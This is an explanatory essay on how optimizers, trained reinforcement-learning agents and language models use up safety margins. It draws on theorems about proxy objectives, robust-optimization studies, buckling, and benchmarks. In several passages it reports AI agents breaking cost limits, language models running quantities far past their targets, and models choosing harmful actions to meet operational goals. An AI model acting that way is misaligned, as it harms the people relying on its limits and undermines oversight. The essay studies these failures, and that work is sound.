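Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their model has a person and a robot. The state of the world consists of several attributes, and the person would like more of each, other things being equal. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so the person can't have as much as they like of everything. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person can't write down everything they care about, so the robot gets a proxy objective that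 increases with some of the attributes and doesn't mention the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the robot keeps raising its proxy score until it gets as close as possible to the highest feasible score, whatever route it takes.

Their first result is that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose one of the missing attributes were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. The new state would be feasible and would score higher, so the supposed final state was not the best one.

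An informal margin fits this description well. On the furnace, let *p* be the daily profit above what the plant earns at 485 °C, and let *w* be the margin in degrees. At 485 °C, *p* is 0 and *w* is 15. Each additional degree adds one to *p* and takes one from *w*, so the resource constraint is *p* + *w* ≤ 15. Maximizing only *p* drives *w* to its lower bound. If the program includes the 500 °C limit, that bound is zero and the furnace runs at 500 °C. If somebody forgot to include the limit, the furnace runs at the highest temperature it can physically reach, 530 °C, and the margin is −30.

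The argument holds only if the missing attribute competes with the objective for a resource. The colour of the control room is also missing from the furnace's objective, but repainting the room would not raise profit, so optimizing for profit gives no reason to do it. An informal margin nearly always competes with the objective, because people keep it by giving up output, fuel or time.

Losing the margin isn't necessarily bad on balance, since the extra profit might be worth it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore proved a second result about when the person must end up worse off. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and give the person at least some chosen level of well-being. The set must be *compact* for every such level, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or something the person considers bad. If it is,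 and at least one missing attribute has a low enough lower bound, the robot will eventually push the person's well-being below the chosen level, however low that is.

The proof uses the same exchange as before. Compactness guarantees that, among the states that give the person at least the chosen level of well-being, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can slightly lower a missing attribute and raise a mentioned one, which gives a higher proxy score than any acceptable state. A robot that maximizes the proxy must therefore end in an unacceptable state. Given some technical assumptions, one case that satisfies the condition is when each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it takes, the more of it there is.

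Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes, the designers' overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

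In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that the second result doesn't show that maximizing a simplified measure leaves people worse off than they were, because the lower bounds may limit how much they lose. In his example, a person cares equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An optimizer that only counts happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, for a total of 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each is worse off, but someone who started with 2 of each is slightly better off.

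For the furnace, the consequences therefore depend on what is true at the lower bound. If 500 °C is the right limit and the control is steady, a margin of zero may do little harm. Neth also points out that compactness excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimization can do harm in such cases too. A wrecked furnace is a finite loss, so the second theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The first theorem does cover it, and is enough to predict that the optimizer will use up the margin. Neth notes that this result concerns only where the optimization ends up, and that predicting how quickly it gets there would require further assumptions about the route.

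Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the setup can help. One is to forbid the robot to alter any attribute that its objective doesn't mention, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the furnace example, this would hold the margin at 15 °C, and any extra profit would have to come from somewhere other than heat. But somebody would have to enforce this even for attributes that nobody has listed.

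The other change is to let the person watch what happens and replace the objective at regular intervals. This helps if the robot wastes nothing, each new objective includes the attributes that currently matter most, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. It doesn't help if the robot might destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, because then the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

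Including an attribute in the objective doesn't necessarily protect it either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study agents whose objectives increase with everything people care about but weigh it differently. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. In general, if there is an outcome that people consider bad but in which nothing they care about can improve without something else getting worse, some objective of this kind leads to an outcome at least as bad. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, and they say that estimating how likely they are would require assumptions about how training selects objectives.

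An engineer can easily add a margin term to the furnace's objective that still sends the optimizer to a limit. If each degree of margin is worth half a unit, the optimizer maximizes *p* + *w*/2. Another degree of heat adds 1 to *p* and subtracts only ½ from the margin term, so the optimizer still goes to 500 °C. At one and a half units per degree, it runs the furnace as cold as the other limits permit. No fixed weight per degree makes 485 °C the single best setting, because the problem is linear again and the best answer is at one end of the range. To get a setting in between, the engineer needs to make each extra degree of margin worth less as the margin grows, just as each extra degree reduces the expected loss from a crossing by less.

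## Finding what a wrong limit costs

The calculations so far assumed the stated limits were correct. In practice, some figures in a problem statement are wrong, but an optimizer usually treats them all as exact. Critics say that optimized solutions therefore tolerate mistakes less well, and simple arithmetic is enough to test much of this claim.

### Several limits at once

The two-product plant's best plan uses all 100 hours of mixing and all 150 hours in the ovens. Suppose the planner misjudged both figures independently and was as likely to guess too high as too low. The plan works only if the mixers really have at least 100 hours and the ovens at least 150. Each condition has a probability of one half, so both hold with a probability of one quarter. For *n* binding limits, the probability is

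(1/2)ⁿ

With ten limits, this is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent.

Smaller errors don't improve these odds. If the planner measures the hours ten times more accurately, the plan overruns by a tenth as much but still fails three times in four. The cautious manager who makes 45 of each product has 10 mixer hours and 15 oven hours to spare. If the errors have standard deviations of 4 hours for the mixers and 6 for the ovens, each margin is 2.5 standard deviations, and both limits hold with a probability of about 99 per cent. Halving the errors would bring this manager's chance of failure below one in a million.

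Errors often have a common cause. If the shift is half an hour shorter than the timetable shows, the planner has overestimated what both machines can do. When all the errors come from a single source and point the same way, the probability that all the limits hold is one half, however many there are. If each error is instead the sum of a shared part and a separate part, all drawn independently from the same bell curve, then all *n* limits hold only if the shared part is favourable enough to outweigh the worst of the separate parts. The probability of this is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 9 per cent for ten limits. Errors can also have opposite signs. If two machines share a fixed supply of power and the planner has divided it wrongly between them, one of the two limits always fails.

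On average, half of the binding limits fail in each of these cases, and correlation changes only how the failures are distributed. With ten independent errors, a plan nearly always breaks some limits and hardly ever breaks all of them, whereas with one shared error it breaks either none or all ten. Correlation therefore helps if a single broken limit is enough to stop the plant, but it is dangerous if the limits are meant to back each other up, like the layers of protection Rasmussen described.

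The equal odds are an assumption. Many binding limits only require that a quantity not be negative, and nobody can misjudge those. If a manufacturer has already lowered the rated load to leave a margin, the limit is much more likely to hold than to fail.

The more options an optimizer has, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good because of an error. Suppose ten recipes for the same product need the same oven time, and each of the planner's ten estimates is independently as likely to be too low as too high. The optimizer picks the recipe with the lowest estimate. That estimate is too low unless all ten are too high, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

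### The furnace with a doubtful limit

The table shows the share of days on which the furnace is too hot under the crews, whose daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C, and under the optimizer, whose standard deviation is 2 °C. It lists the optimizer at two settings, 495.1 °C for a charge of 100 units per crossing and 493.4 °C for the charge of about 1,130 units that would justify the crews' margin.

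| | Limit is exactly 500 °C | Limit is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 °C | Limit is really 492 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews at 485 °C | 0.13% | 1% | 8% |
| Optimizer at 495.1 °C | 0.7% | 14% | 94% |
| Optimizer at 493.4 °C | 0.05% | 7% | 76% |

The middle column combines the daily variation with the uncertainty about the limit. For the optimizer at 495.1 °C, standard deviations of 2 and 4 °C combine to about 4.5 °C, so its 4.9 °C margin is only 1.1 standard deviations. The crews' figures combine to 6.4 °C, so their 15 °C margin is still 2.3 standard deviations.

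With the higher charge, the optimizer is safer than the crews as long as the limit is right. But when the limit is uncertain by 4 °C, the optimizer exceeds it about seven times as often as the crews do. They exceed it equally often when the uncertainty is about 1 °C, which is a demanding standard for a figure from a data sheet.

The damage comes from moving the average closer to the limit, not from the steadier control. If the furnace had stayed at an average of 485 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, it would exceed a true limit of 492 °C on only one day in about 4,300.

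The 14 per cent figure is an average over all the places where the limit might be. A real furnace has only one limit, so the figure does not mean one bad day a week. The limit has an even chance of being 500 °C or higher, in which case the optimizer crosses it on at most one day in 140. It also has an 11 per cent chance of being below 495.1 °C, and then the furnace is too hot on most days. Because the error in the limit persists from day to day, the probability of a fortnight without a crossing is about 64 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if the bad days were independent.

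Frequent crossings of the true limit can help the engineers if they notice each one at once and it does no lasting harm. With a true limit of 492 °C, the optimizer at 495.1 °C would probably expose the error on its first day, while the crews would take about 12 days on average. The engineers could then correct the limit they had set. But if each hot day adds invisible cracks to the lining, the optimizer adds them on about 340 days a year and the crews on about 30.

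An average is also little use to a company with a single furnace. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, a textbook on planning with uncertain data, compare a weekly lottery with a pension fund. Long-run frequencies matter to a regular lottery player, who takes part in hundreds of draws, but each person goes through the "pension fund lottery" only once. A company with hundreds of furnaces is more like the lottery player, unless all its limits come from the same wrong data sheet.

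### Tiny errors in ninety linear programs

The furnace has one uncertain limit, but an industrial plan may have hundreds, each with many estimated coefficients. NETLIB is a public collection of linear programs that developers use to test solvers. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examines how small errors would affect the optimal solutions of 90 of these programs.

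Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) explain in *Robust optimization* how they first decided which numbers might be wrong. They treated coefficients as exact if they belonged to equality constraints or were simple fractions with denominators of 100 or less. They assumed that the rest, such as −8.598819, described some device or process that nobody could measure perfectly. They then solved each program with commercial software, kept the resulting plan fixed and randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01 per cent.

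In 13 of the 90 programs, the plan then broke at least one limit by more than 50 per cent of the number it had to stay above or below, such as the 100 hours of mixing. In six of those 13, the violation was more than 100 per cent, and in one of them, PILOT4, it reached 210,000 per cent.

One constraint from PILOT4 shows where such numbers come from. It requires a weighted sum of the plan's quantities to be at least 23.4, and the optimal plan makes it exactly 23.4. That total is the small difference between one term worth about 104,958 and other terms worth about 104,935. If the coefficients of the subtracted terms are wrong by 0.1 per cent, the total can fall by about 105, which is 450 per cent of the required 23.4. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the plan violated this constraint half the time, as one would expect for a single binding limit. In 18 per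 cent of the draws, the total fell short by more than 150 per cent of the required amount.

These percentages may exaggerate the practical problem. A shortfall of 105 is small next to quantities of 100,000, and a violation of 210,000 per cent is possible only where the terms add up to at least 20 million times the right-hand side. If the 23.4 is net output promised to a customer, the factory may have nothing to deliver, but if it is a balance between two stores, a foreman might correct the shortfall in an afternoon.

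The study doesn't show, however, that the other 77 plans were sound. Most forecasts and many measurements are wrong by far more than 0.01 per cent, and a plan that broke a limit by 40 per cent would not have been among the 13.

Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that PILOT4 describes one particular decision, whose true data are fixed even though nobody knows them exactly. The random draws therefore also don't represent changes from one day to the next. If the true data are unfavourable, the plan will fail every time somebody uses it.

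Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then looked for *robust* solutions, which stay feasible for every error within a stated range. For errors of up to 0.1 per cent, ten times larger than those in the first test, the robust solution to each program was at most 1 per cent worse than the original optimum. A human planner might well accept that loss to get the tolerance for error that the original plans lacked.

The loss was small partly because the errors were small. In the two-product plant, allowing for a 0.1 per cent shortfall in both machines' hours costs 0.1 per cent of the profit, while the cautious manager's 10 per cent allowance costs 10 per cent. Robustness can also appear to sacrifice more than it does. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized an antenna of 40 concentric rings, choosing a weight for each ring so that the antenna would pick up signals from the wanted directions and as little as possible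 from elsewhere. On a scale where the wanted response is about 1, the optimal design let in 0.018 from the other directions, but only with exact weights, which nobody can set. With errors of up to 0.1 per cent in the weights, this unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536 in a hundred trials, which makes the antenna useless. A robust design let in 0.065, more than three times the optimal design's figure, but this hardly changed when the errors were added.

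These results are limited evidence about human planners. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski were promoting a method, so they had a reason to pick striking examples. They also compared optimal plans only with robust ones, not with plans drawn up by experienced people. A planner who had never heard of robust optimization might have left enough slack for the errors, or might have produced a plan that was fragile and more expensive.

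Anyone who runs an optimizer can repeat the first half of the study by keeping the recommended plan fixed, changing the uncertain inputs by realistic amounts, and counting the limits the plan then breaks.

### How optimization can make collapse sudden

In the furnace example, optimization affected how often the temperature crossed the limit but did not change the furnace itself. When an optimizer designs a structure, it can also change what happens once the limit is crossed.

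Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized a truss, a frame of thin bars joined at their ends, to be as rigid as possible under one specified load for a fixed total weight. A stray load one hundredth as large could produce 17 times as much *compliance*, a measure of how far a structure gives way. The problem included no other loads, so using material to resist them would not have improved the solution. A robust truss of the same weight had only 0.24 per cent more compliance under the specified load, and small stray loads barely affected it.

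Buckling creates a subtler problem. A thin ruler pressed at its ends stays straight until the force reaches a critical load, then bows sideways. The shape a structure buckles into is called a *buckling mode*, and most structures have several, each with its own critical load. For example, a metal plate with stiffening ribs can bow as a whole, or the thin sheet between the ribs can wrinkle.

Suppose the sheet would wrinkle only at twice the load that bows the whole plate. An optimizer minimizing weight can make the sheet thinner and move some of the metal into the ribs. This saves weight until the two critical loads are equal, at which point both limits bind. The result is a corner solution like those linear programs produce, although the equations here are not linear.

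In 1972, J. M. T. Thompson warned that optimization could cause instability in this way. Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, repeat an earlier warning about the "danger of naive optimization". They write that optimized structures often become more sensitive to small imperfections, such as manufacturing errors and material defects, which sharply reduce the load at which the structures buckle.

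This happens because the modes interact. When the two critical loads are far apart, the plate bows at the lower one but can still carry load, so people nearby may get a warning. When the loads are close together, bowing compresses one side of the plate more, and the sheet on that side wrinkles. The wrinkled sheet is less stiff, so the plate bows further, which causes more wrinkling. The plate can carry less and less as it deforms, so it collapses suddenly if the load stays on it.

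*On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) reduces the problem to an example small enough to work through by hand. A designer chooses the width and material strength of a column with a fixed length and a square cross-section. The cost is proportional to the strength multiplied by the volume. The model treats the column as a rigid bar standing on a spring that resists tilting. The column can fail by buckling, when the load tips the bar over, or by yielding, when the load squashes the material. The example therefore has only one buckling mode, which interacts with yielding.

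A naive designer requires the buckling load and the yield load each to be at least the load the column has to carry. The cheapest column that meets both conditions makes all three loads equal. This causes trouble because a real material yields, and the column then gets weaker the further it leans. If the material could never yield, the spring would hold slightly more load as the column leaned further.

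Kouhia and colleagues give the greatest load that a slightly tilted column can carry as

*P*max = *P*b (1 − *S* θ₀^(2/3))

where *P*b is the buckling load of a perfectly upright column, θ₀ is the initial tilt and *S* measures how sensitive the design is to imperfections. The formula holds for small tilts and follows a law that the Dutch engineer W. T. Koiter derived in 1945. Because of the power of two thirds, tiny imperfections matter a great deal. A builder who reduces the tilt to an eighth of its size still has a quarter of the original loss in strength.

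Slender columns lose the most strength. In a simplified version of the model that ignores the effect of compression on bending strength, an initial tilt of one millimetre per metre weakens a naively optimized column by about 14 per cent if its length is 10 times its width, and by about 20 per cent if its length is 20 times its width. Both columns were supposed to carry exactly the design load, so both fail below it.

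These odds are worse than those for ordinary binding limits. A planner who misjudges the mixing hours may have more hours than expected, but a column is weaker whichever way it leans. No builder makes a perfectly upright column, so the naive design practically never carries its full load.

Kouhia and colleagues then required the tilted column to carry the design load and added the sensitivity *S* to the objective alongside the cost. In the cases they worked out, the best designs always used the weakest material allowed, which meant a thicker column. The new optimum was again at a limit, the lower bound on material strength, but crossing that limit is not dangerous.

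Larger structures have more buckling modes that an optimizer can make coincide. *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018) covers methods that decide which parts of a structure should contain material, and warns that many buckling modes are likely to become active in such designs. *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2026) proposes a way to determine how many modes coincide at the optimum, a number that standard calculations can get wrong.

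According to *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025), a stricter limit on the buckling load controls the load at which a design fails, but doesn't properly control what happens afterwards or how sensitive the design is to imperfections. The paper instead puts limits on numbers that describe how the structure behaves just after it buckles, which reduced the sensitivity.

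The effect does not occur in every optimized structure. Bars in tension don't buckle, and a structure whose buckling loads stay well apart remains stable after it first bends. Other requirements, such as a minimum sheet thickness, can keep the loads apart. Ohsaki and Ikeda found some optimized structures to be safe, and in one of their examples an optimized dome made of bars was less sensitive to imperfections than an unoptimized one.

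For the same reason, the result doesn't transfer automatically to furnaces or crew rosters. A plant that runs at two limits will fail more abruptly only if trouble at one limit worsens trouble at the other. A furnace might meet this condition if overheating weakened the lining, which then let heat into the steel shell. If the furnace also ran at the shell's temperature limit, the shell would have no margin left when the lining began to fail.

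## Checking how trained agents treat limits

An exact optimizer goes right up to a limit if doing so improves its score. Developers train an agent, which is a neural network, by repeatedly rewarding it for good results and adjusting it slightly. This training doesn't solve for the best answer, so the agent might stop short of a limit that an exact optimizer would reach, or go past it.

### Training under a limit on average cost

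In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a reward at each step. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. Training changes the policy to raise the average total reward over an *episode*, which is one complete run of the task. *Constrained reinforcement learning* adds a cost, which counts undesirable events such as hitting an obstacle. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

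maximize *J*R(π) subject to *J*C(π) ≤ *d*

where *J*R is the expected reward per episode, *J*C is the expected cost and *d* is the limit. "Expected" means averaged over many episodes, so a single episode can cost far more than *d*.

For the furnace, an episode could last 1,000 days, with a reward of 1 per degree per day and a cost of 1 for each day above 500 °C. A cost limit of 10 then allows an average of ten days above 500 °C per episode.

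A common way to enforce the limit is to charge the agent an amount λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, for each unit of cost. The agent trains on

*J*R(π) − λ(*J*C(π) − *d*)

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training alternates between two updates. One improves the policy while the charge stays fixed. The other changes the charge, which tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and fall when it doesn't. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, write the second update as

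new λ = max(0, λ + η(*J*C − *d*))

where η sets the size of the step.

Suppose automatic control holds the furnace's daily standard deviation at 2 °C, η is 1 and the charge starts at 1,000. The best policy is then to run at an average of 493.5 °C, which gives about 0.6 hot days per episode. That is 9.4 below the limit, so the charge falls to about 991. The best average is then slightly higher, and further updates continue to lower the charge and raise the average. If the charge starts at 50, the best average is 495.7 °C, which gives 16 hot days, and the charge rises to 56. From either starting value, the charge settles at about 75, with an average of 495.3 °C and exactly ten hot days.

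So when incurring more cost raises reward, any unused allowance lowers the charge until the agent uses it. Training can settle below the limit only if the charge has fallen to zero, which means further cost would add no reward. This is complementary slackness again, with λ as the shadow price. The furnace still averages 4.7 °C below 500 °C, but it needs that margin just to stay within the limit of ten hot days. An engineer who set the limit at ten hoping for two hot days would still get about ten.

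How the multiplier is updated can also change what the limit means. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) mentions a simpler rule, which raises the multiplier by 0.01 after an episode that breaks the constraint and otherwise lowers it by 0.01. These steps cancel out when half the episodes break the constraint, so the multiplier would tend to settle at a value that produces that rate if incurring more cost brings more reward. The rule also ignores the size of a violation, so an episode one unit over the limit has the same effect as one a thousand units over.

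In practice, the penalty reacts late. Belouadah and colleagues explain that a policy behaves unsafely while the multiplier is still small and becomes too cautious once the multiplier is large, so training oscillates around the limit. Their method adds a correction when the policy breaks the limit, scaled by how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy, and they report that policies return to safety faster. The correction vanishes inside the limit, and they prove that it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged. A better algorithm of this kind therefore makes training approach the limit more steadily but does not move the stopping point away from it.

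### How close trained policies come

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) follows agents through training on four simulated tasks, with cost limits of 1.5 and 2.0. In a parking task, the cost initially spiked above 50, but late in training it stayed below the limit, mostly between about 1.0 and 1.5. On the other tasks, average costs were often below the limit by the end, but some still exceeded it at times. These averages cover successive policies and, according to the paper, don't show that any single policy is within the limit.

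The parking result is fairly close to the mathematical prediction, but a larger set of measurements is much further from it. These come from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), which tested agents on Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push an object without committing safety violations, which add to a penalty score called the cost. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body such as the two-legged Walker2d has to run, and every step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average cost of 25.

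Their two main comparisons list 25 average costs for standard algorithms, each from one to four training runs. The costs range from 1.6 to 548. Six are below the limit and 19 are above it, all by more than 5.

So these agents did not settle at the limit as the theory predicts. Tetteh and Fleming point out that when a neural network represents the policy, the multiplier method doesn't guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit. The tests may also have contributed to the gap, because they used each policy's mean action, while agents usually add some randomness to their actions during training. That difference can change the cost.

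This imprecision made most of the trained agents less safe than an exact optimizer, which would have kept the average at 25 or below. Their averages exceeded that limit, several by a factor of two to four.

### The worst tenth of episodes

A policy that meets the limit on average can still be dangerous. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The multiplier cannot correct this, because it responds only to the average.

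They therefore also measured the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, which statisticians call *conditional value at risk*. In the example it is 100. They call a policy tail-safe if this figure is also no more than 25. Since cost is never negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, so a policy that just meets a mean limit of 25 could average 250 over its worst tenth of episodes.

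They tested each final policy on 100 new episodes. The table shows the results for PointGoal1, the only navigation task on which they compared all five standard algorithms. Three of these combine a general training method with a Lagrange multiplier, while FOCOPS and CPO build the limit into each policy update.

| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
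| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO is the only algorithm that keeps its average cost within the limit. It earns about a ninth as much reward as the best three, and its worst episodes are no better than theirs. On two harder tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 246 and 455, or up to 18 times the limit.

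The PointPush1 task closely matches the 90-and-10 example. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost there was only 8, about a third of its allowance, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 76, or 9.5 times the mean. Nearly all the cost therefore came from that tenth, which an inspector who looked only at the average would have missed.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger ways of enforcing the limit on navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. In the first, the agent pursued reward only in states from which it predicted it could stay safe. In the second, it could see how much of its cost allowance remained, and it received a penalty instead of a reward once it exceeded the allowance. The third set the multiplier from the worst recent episodes, and the fourth estimated the tail cost of each possible action. None of the policies that went through the full test was tail-safe. As the penalties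 grew, the reward fell toward zero, while the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 still had a cost above about 130.

On three of the four locomotion tasks, by contrast, a controller that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work was tail-safe in every training run, and on the fourth it was tail-safe in four of five runs. Its average costs were between 0 and 2.4, so it left nearly all of the allowance unused. It kept λ fixed for each task, which meant an unused allowance could not lower the penalty. But the fixed λ can't be the full explanation, because SAC-Lagrangian was also tail-safe on two of the locomotion tasks.

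Standard algorithms also produced tail-safe policies on locomotion tasks after training with an average limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 10 had no cost in its worst tenth and earned a reward of 1,693. PPO-Lagrangian failed on the same task with every limit tested. Each test was run only once, so the results show that a lower limit can work but give little evidence of how reliably it does. The average cost alone can rule out a worst tenth above 25 only if it is no more than 2.5.

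Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when an agent can often earn a high reward in a safe episode. Their controller stayed within the limit in 100 per cent of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5 per cent of Walker2d episodes, and still ran well. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent of episodes were both safe and high in reward.

One test of this idea varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the reward fell to 6.8 and that cost reached 397. The run with two hazards did not fit the pattern. It earned no reward, and the cost in its worst tenth was 116 even though 94 per cent of its episodes were safe. Each setting had only one training run, and none was tail-safe. Across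 the whole study, at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result.

The equivalent question for the furnace is whether it can earn well on a day when it stays cool. If it can, a tighter limit should improve the worst years while reducing profit only modestly. If nearly all the profit comes from running hot, training may produce a furnace that earns little and still overheats badly in some years.

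### Language models with a target to hold

Language models are not usually trained with a cost limit. Someone who puts a language model in charge of a process describes the goals and limits in words and relies on the model to follow them.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well this works in four very simple simulations, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models released in 2024. Each model completed ten 100-step trials of each task. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

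In the easiest task, each model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly kept it close to the target and could wait when it was too high. A harder version had two such quantities, which didn't affect each other. Both models tended to push one quantity far past its target, and they sometimes neglected the other.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. From step 42 it kept adding to the second quantity, which ended 227 above its target. In another trial, it began adding increasing amounts at step 31 and finished 10,978 above the target. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, for a reward of 325 and a penalty of nearly 110,000.

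Another task had the model divide up to ten units per step between two goals. The more a goal had already received, the less each new unit was worth, and the model was penalized if the totals drifted apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku spread the units over both goals at first, but in one trial it gave all ten to the same goal from step 11 until the end. On the last step, it received a reward of 0.94 and a penalty of 460. GPT-4o mini did the same from step 6 in a trial whose instructions included a hint that balance was necessary. The hint improved results overall but did not prevent such failures.

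Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rate. Some trials went well to the end, and in many the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing. They chose their printed examples because the failures were clear, so the steps at which those failures began, which range from 6 to 67, may not be typical. Deciding where a failure begins is also partly a matter of judgement. In the trial marked as failing at step 67, the quantity was already 48 above its target five steps earlier. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say they did not combine the trials because failures begin at different steps and affect different goals, which an average would hide. They add that models usually do not recover once they start to fail.

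An exact optimizer would have avoided these failures, although they look like single-minded optimization. The rewards already included a reason to stop, and the best-scoring behaviour was also the desired one, which was to keep the two totals balanced. The results are therefore poor evidence that language models maximize what people tell them to. They do suggest that a model may stop respecting a target or penalty in its instructions partway through a long job.

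Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. The models may copy their own recent answers, which would be consistent with a model repeating the same pair of numbers for 90 steps. They may default to treating more as better. Their training may also have added different rewards together in fixed proportions, which favours extreme solutions for the same reason that linear programs have optimal solutions at corners of the feasible region. None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

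The remaining task shows that models can also err by using too little. They harvested a resource that grew back faster when they left more of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took more than was good for the long-term harvest. In one trial, GPT-4o mini let the resource reach its maximum of 20 and then took an average of about 3 units per step, although the regrowth formula would have supported 5. This left a wide margin, but only because the model was repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4, not because it had estimated the danger.

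Tests of larger decisions mostly record whether a model breaks a rule. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight language models on 828 cases in simulated economic settings. The pressure to behave unsafely came from a user's request, other actors, or the agent's own performance objective. Every model committed violations, at rates from 8.5 to 40.6 per cent of cases. *ManagerBench* (2025) reports that many models chose harmful actions to reach an operational goal, although their ratings of which option was more harmful broadly agreed with people's, so the harmful choices apparently did not come from a failure to recognize harm.

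An agent that spends $999 of a $1,000 budget and one that spends $700 both count as compliant, so a violation rate doesn't measure how much room a compliant agent leaves. To measure this, a tester could give an agent the same job with budgets of $1,000, $1,200 and $1,400 and record what it spends. If more spending always improves the result, an exact optimizer would spend the whole budget each time. A satisficer would spend the same amount whatever the budget. An agent that had learned the human habit of keeping something in reserve might spend about nine tenths of each budget. The same test would work for deadlines or temperatures. The tester should run it long enough to catch failures that begin after 40 or 60 steps.

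### Whether deep learning produces extremes

Some critics think the mathematics of exact optimizers is a poor guide to neural networks in general. They say the warning that forgotten variables go to extreme values is largely false for deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Training adjusts a network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and most of these don't become extreme. In one standard mathematical description of very wide networks, the average parameter hardly changes.

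This is true of parameters, but the theorem on omitted attributes is about the state of the world. A controller could set the furnace to 485 °C plus the sum of a million parameters, all of which start at zero. If training raised each parameter by 0.000015, the furnace would reach 500 °C and the margin would be gone, even though nothing inside the controller would look extreme.

The critics have a better argument about behaviour, which is that strong training on a measure evidently need not produce something that pursues the measure by every available route. GPT-3, an early large language model, went through extensive training to predict text accurately, but if someone asks it to choose its own training text, it doesn't default to whatever is easiest to predict. Similarly, parts of the human visual system seem to learn by reducing prediction errors, yet people don't spend their lives in dark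 rooms, where there would be little to get wrong.

But GPT-3 had no control over its text during training, so training never rewarded it for choosing easy passages. A reinforcement learning agent is rewarded for the results of its actions. If a hotter furnace earns more, training will tend to strengthen whatever makes the furnace hotter, whether or not the network represents profit. The critics' examples are therefore weakest as evidence about the kind of agent someone would train to run a furnace.

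A trained policy differs from an explicit search. If engineers raise a furnace's stated limit from 500 to 510 °C, a linear program will move to 510 °C the next time it runs. A trained policy may stay at 500 °C until somebody retrains it. It may also stop at 490 °C because training never happened to find anything better. In that case the furnace has a margin, but another round of training could remove it without anyone changing the objective or the limit.

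In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) start from much the same observation as the critics but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective, because the network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it has found the best parameters. The objective is also only an approximation of what the developers want, or a *proxy* for it. They say that strong optimization can make these gaps dangerous. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

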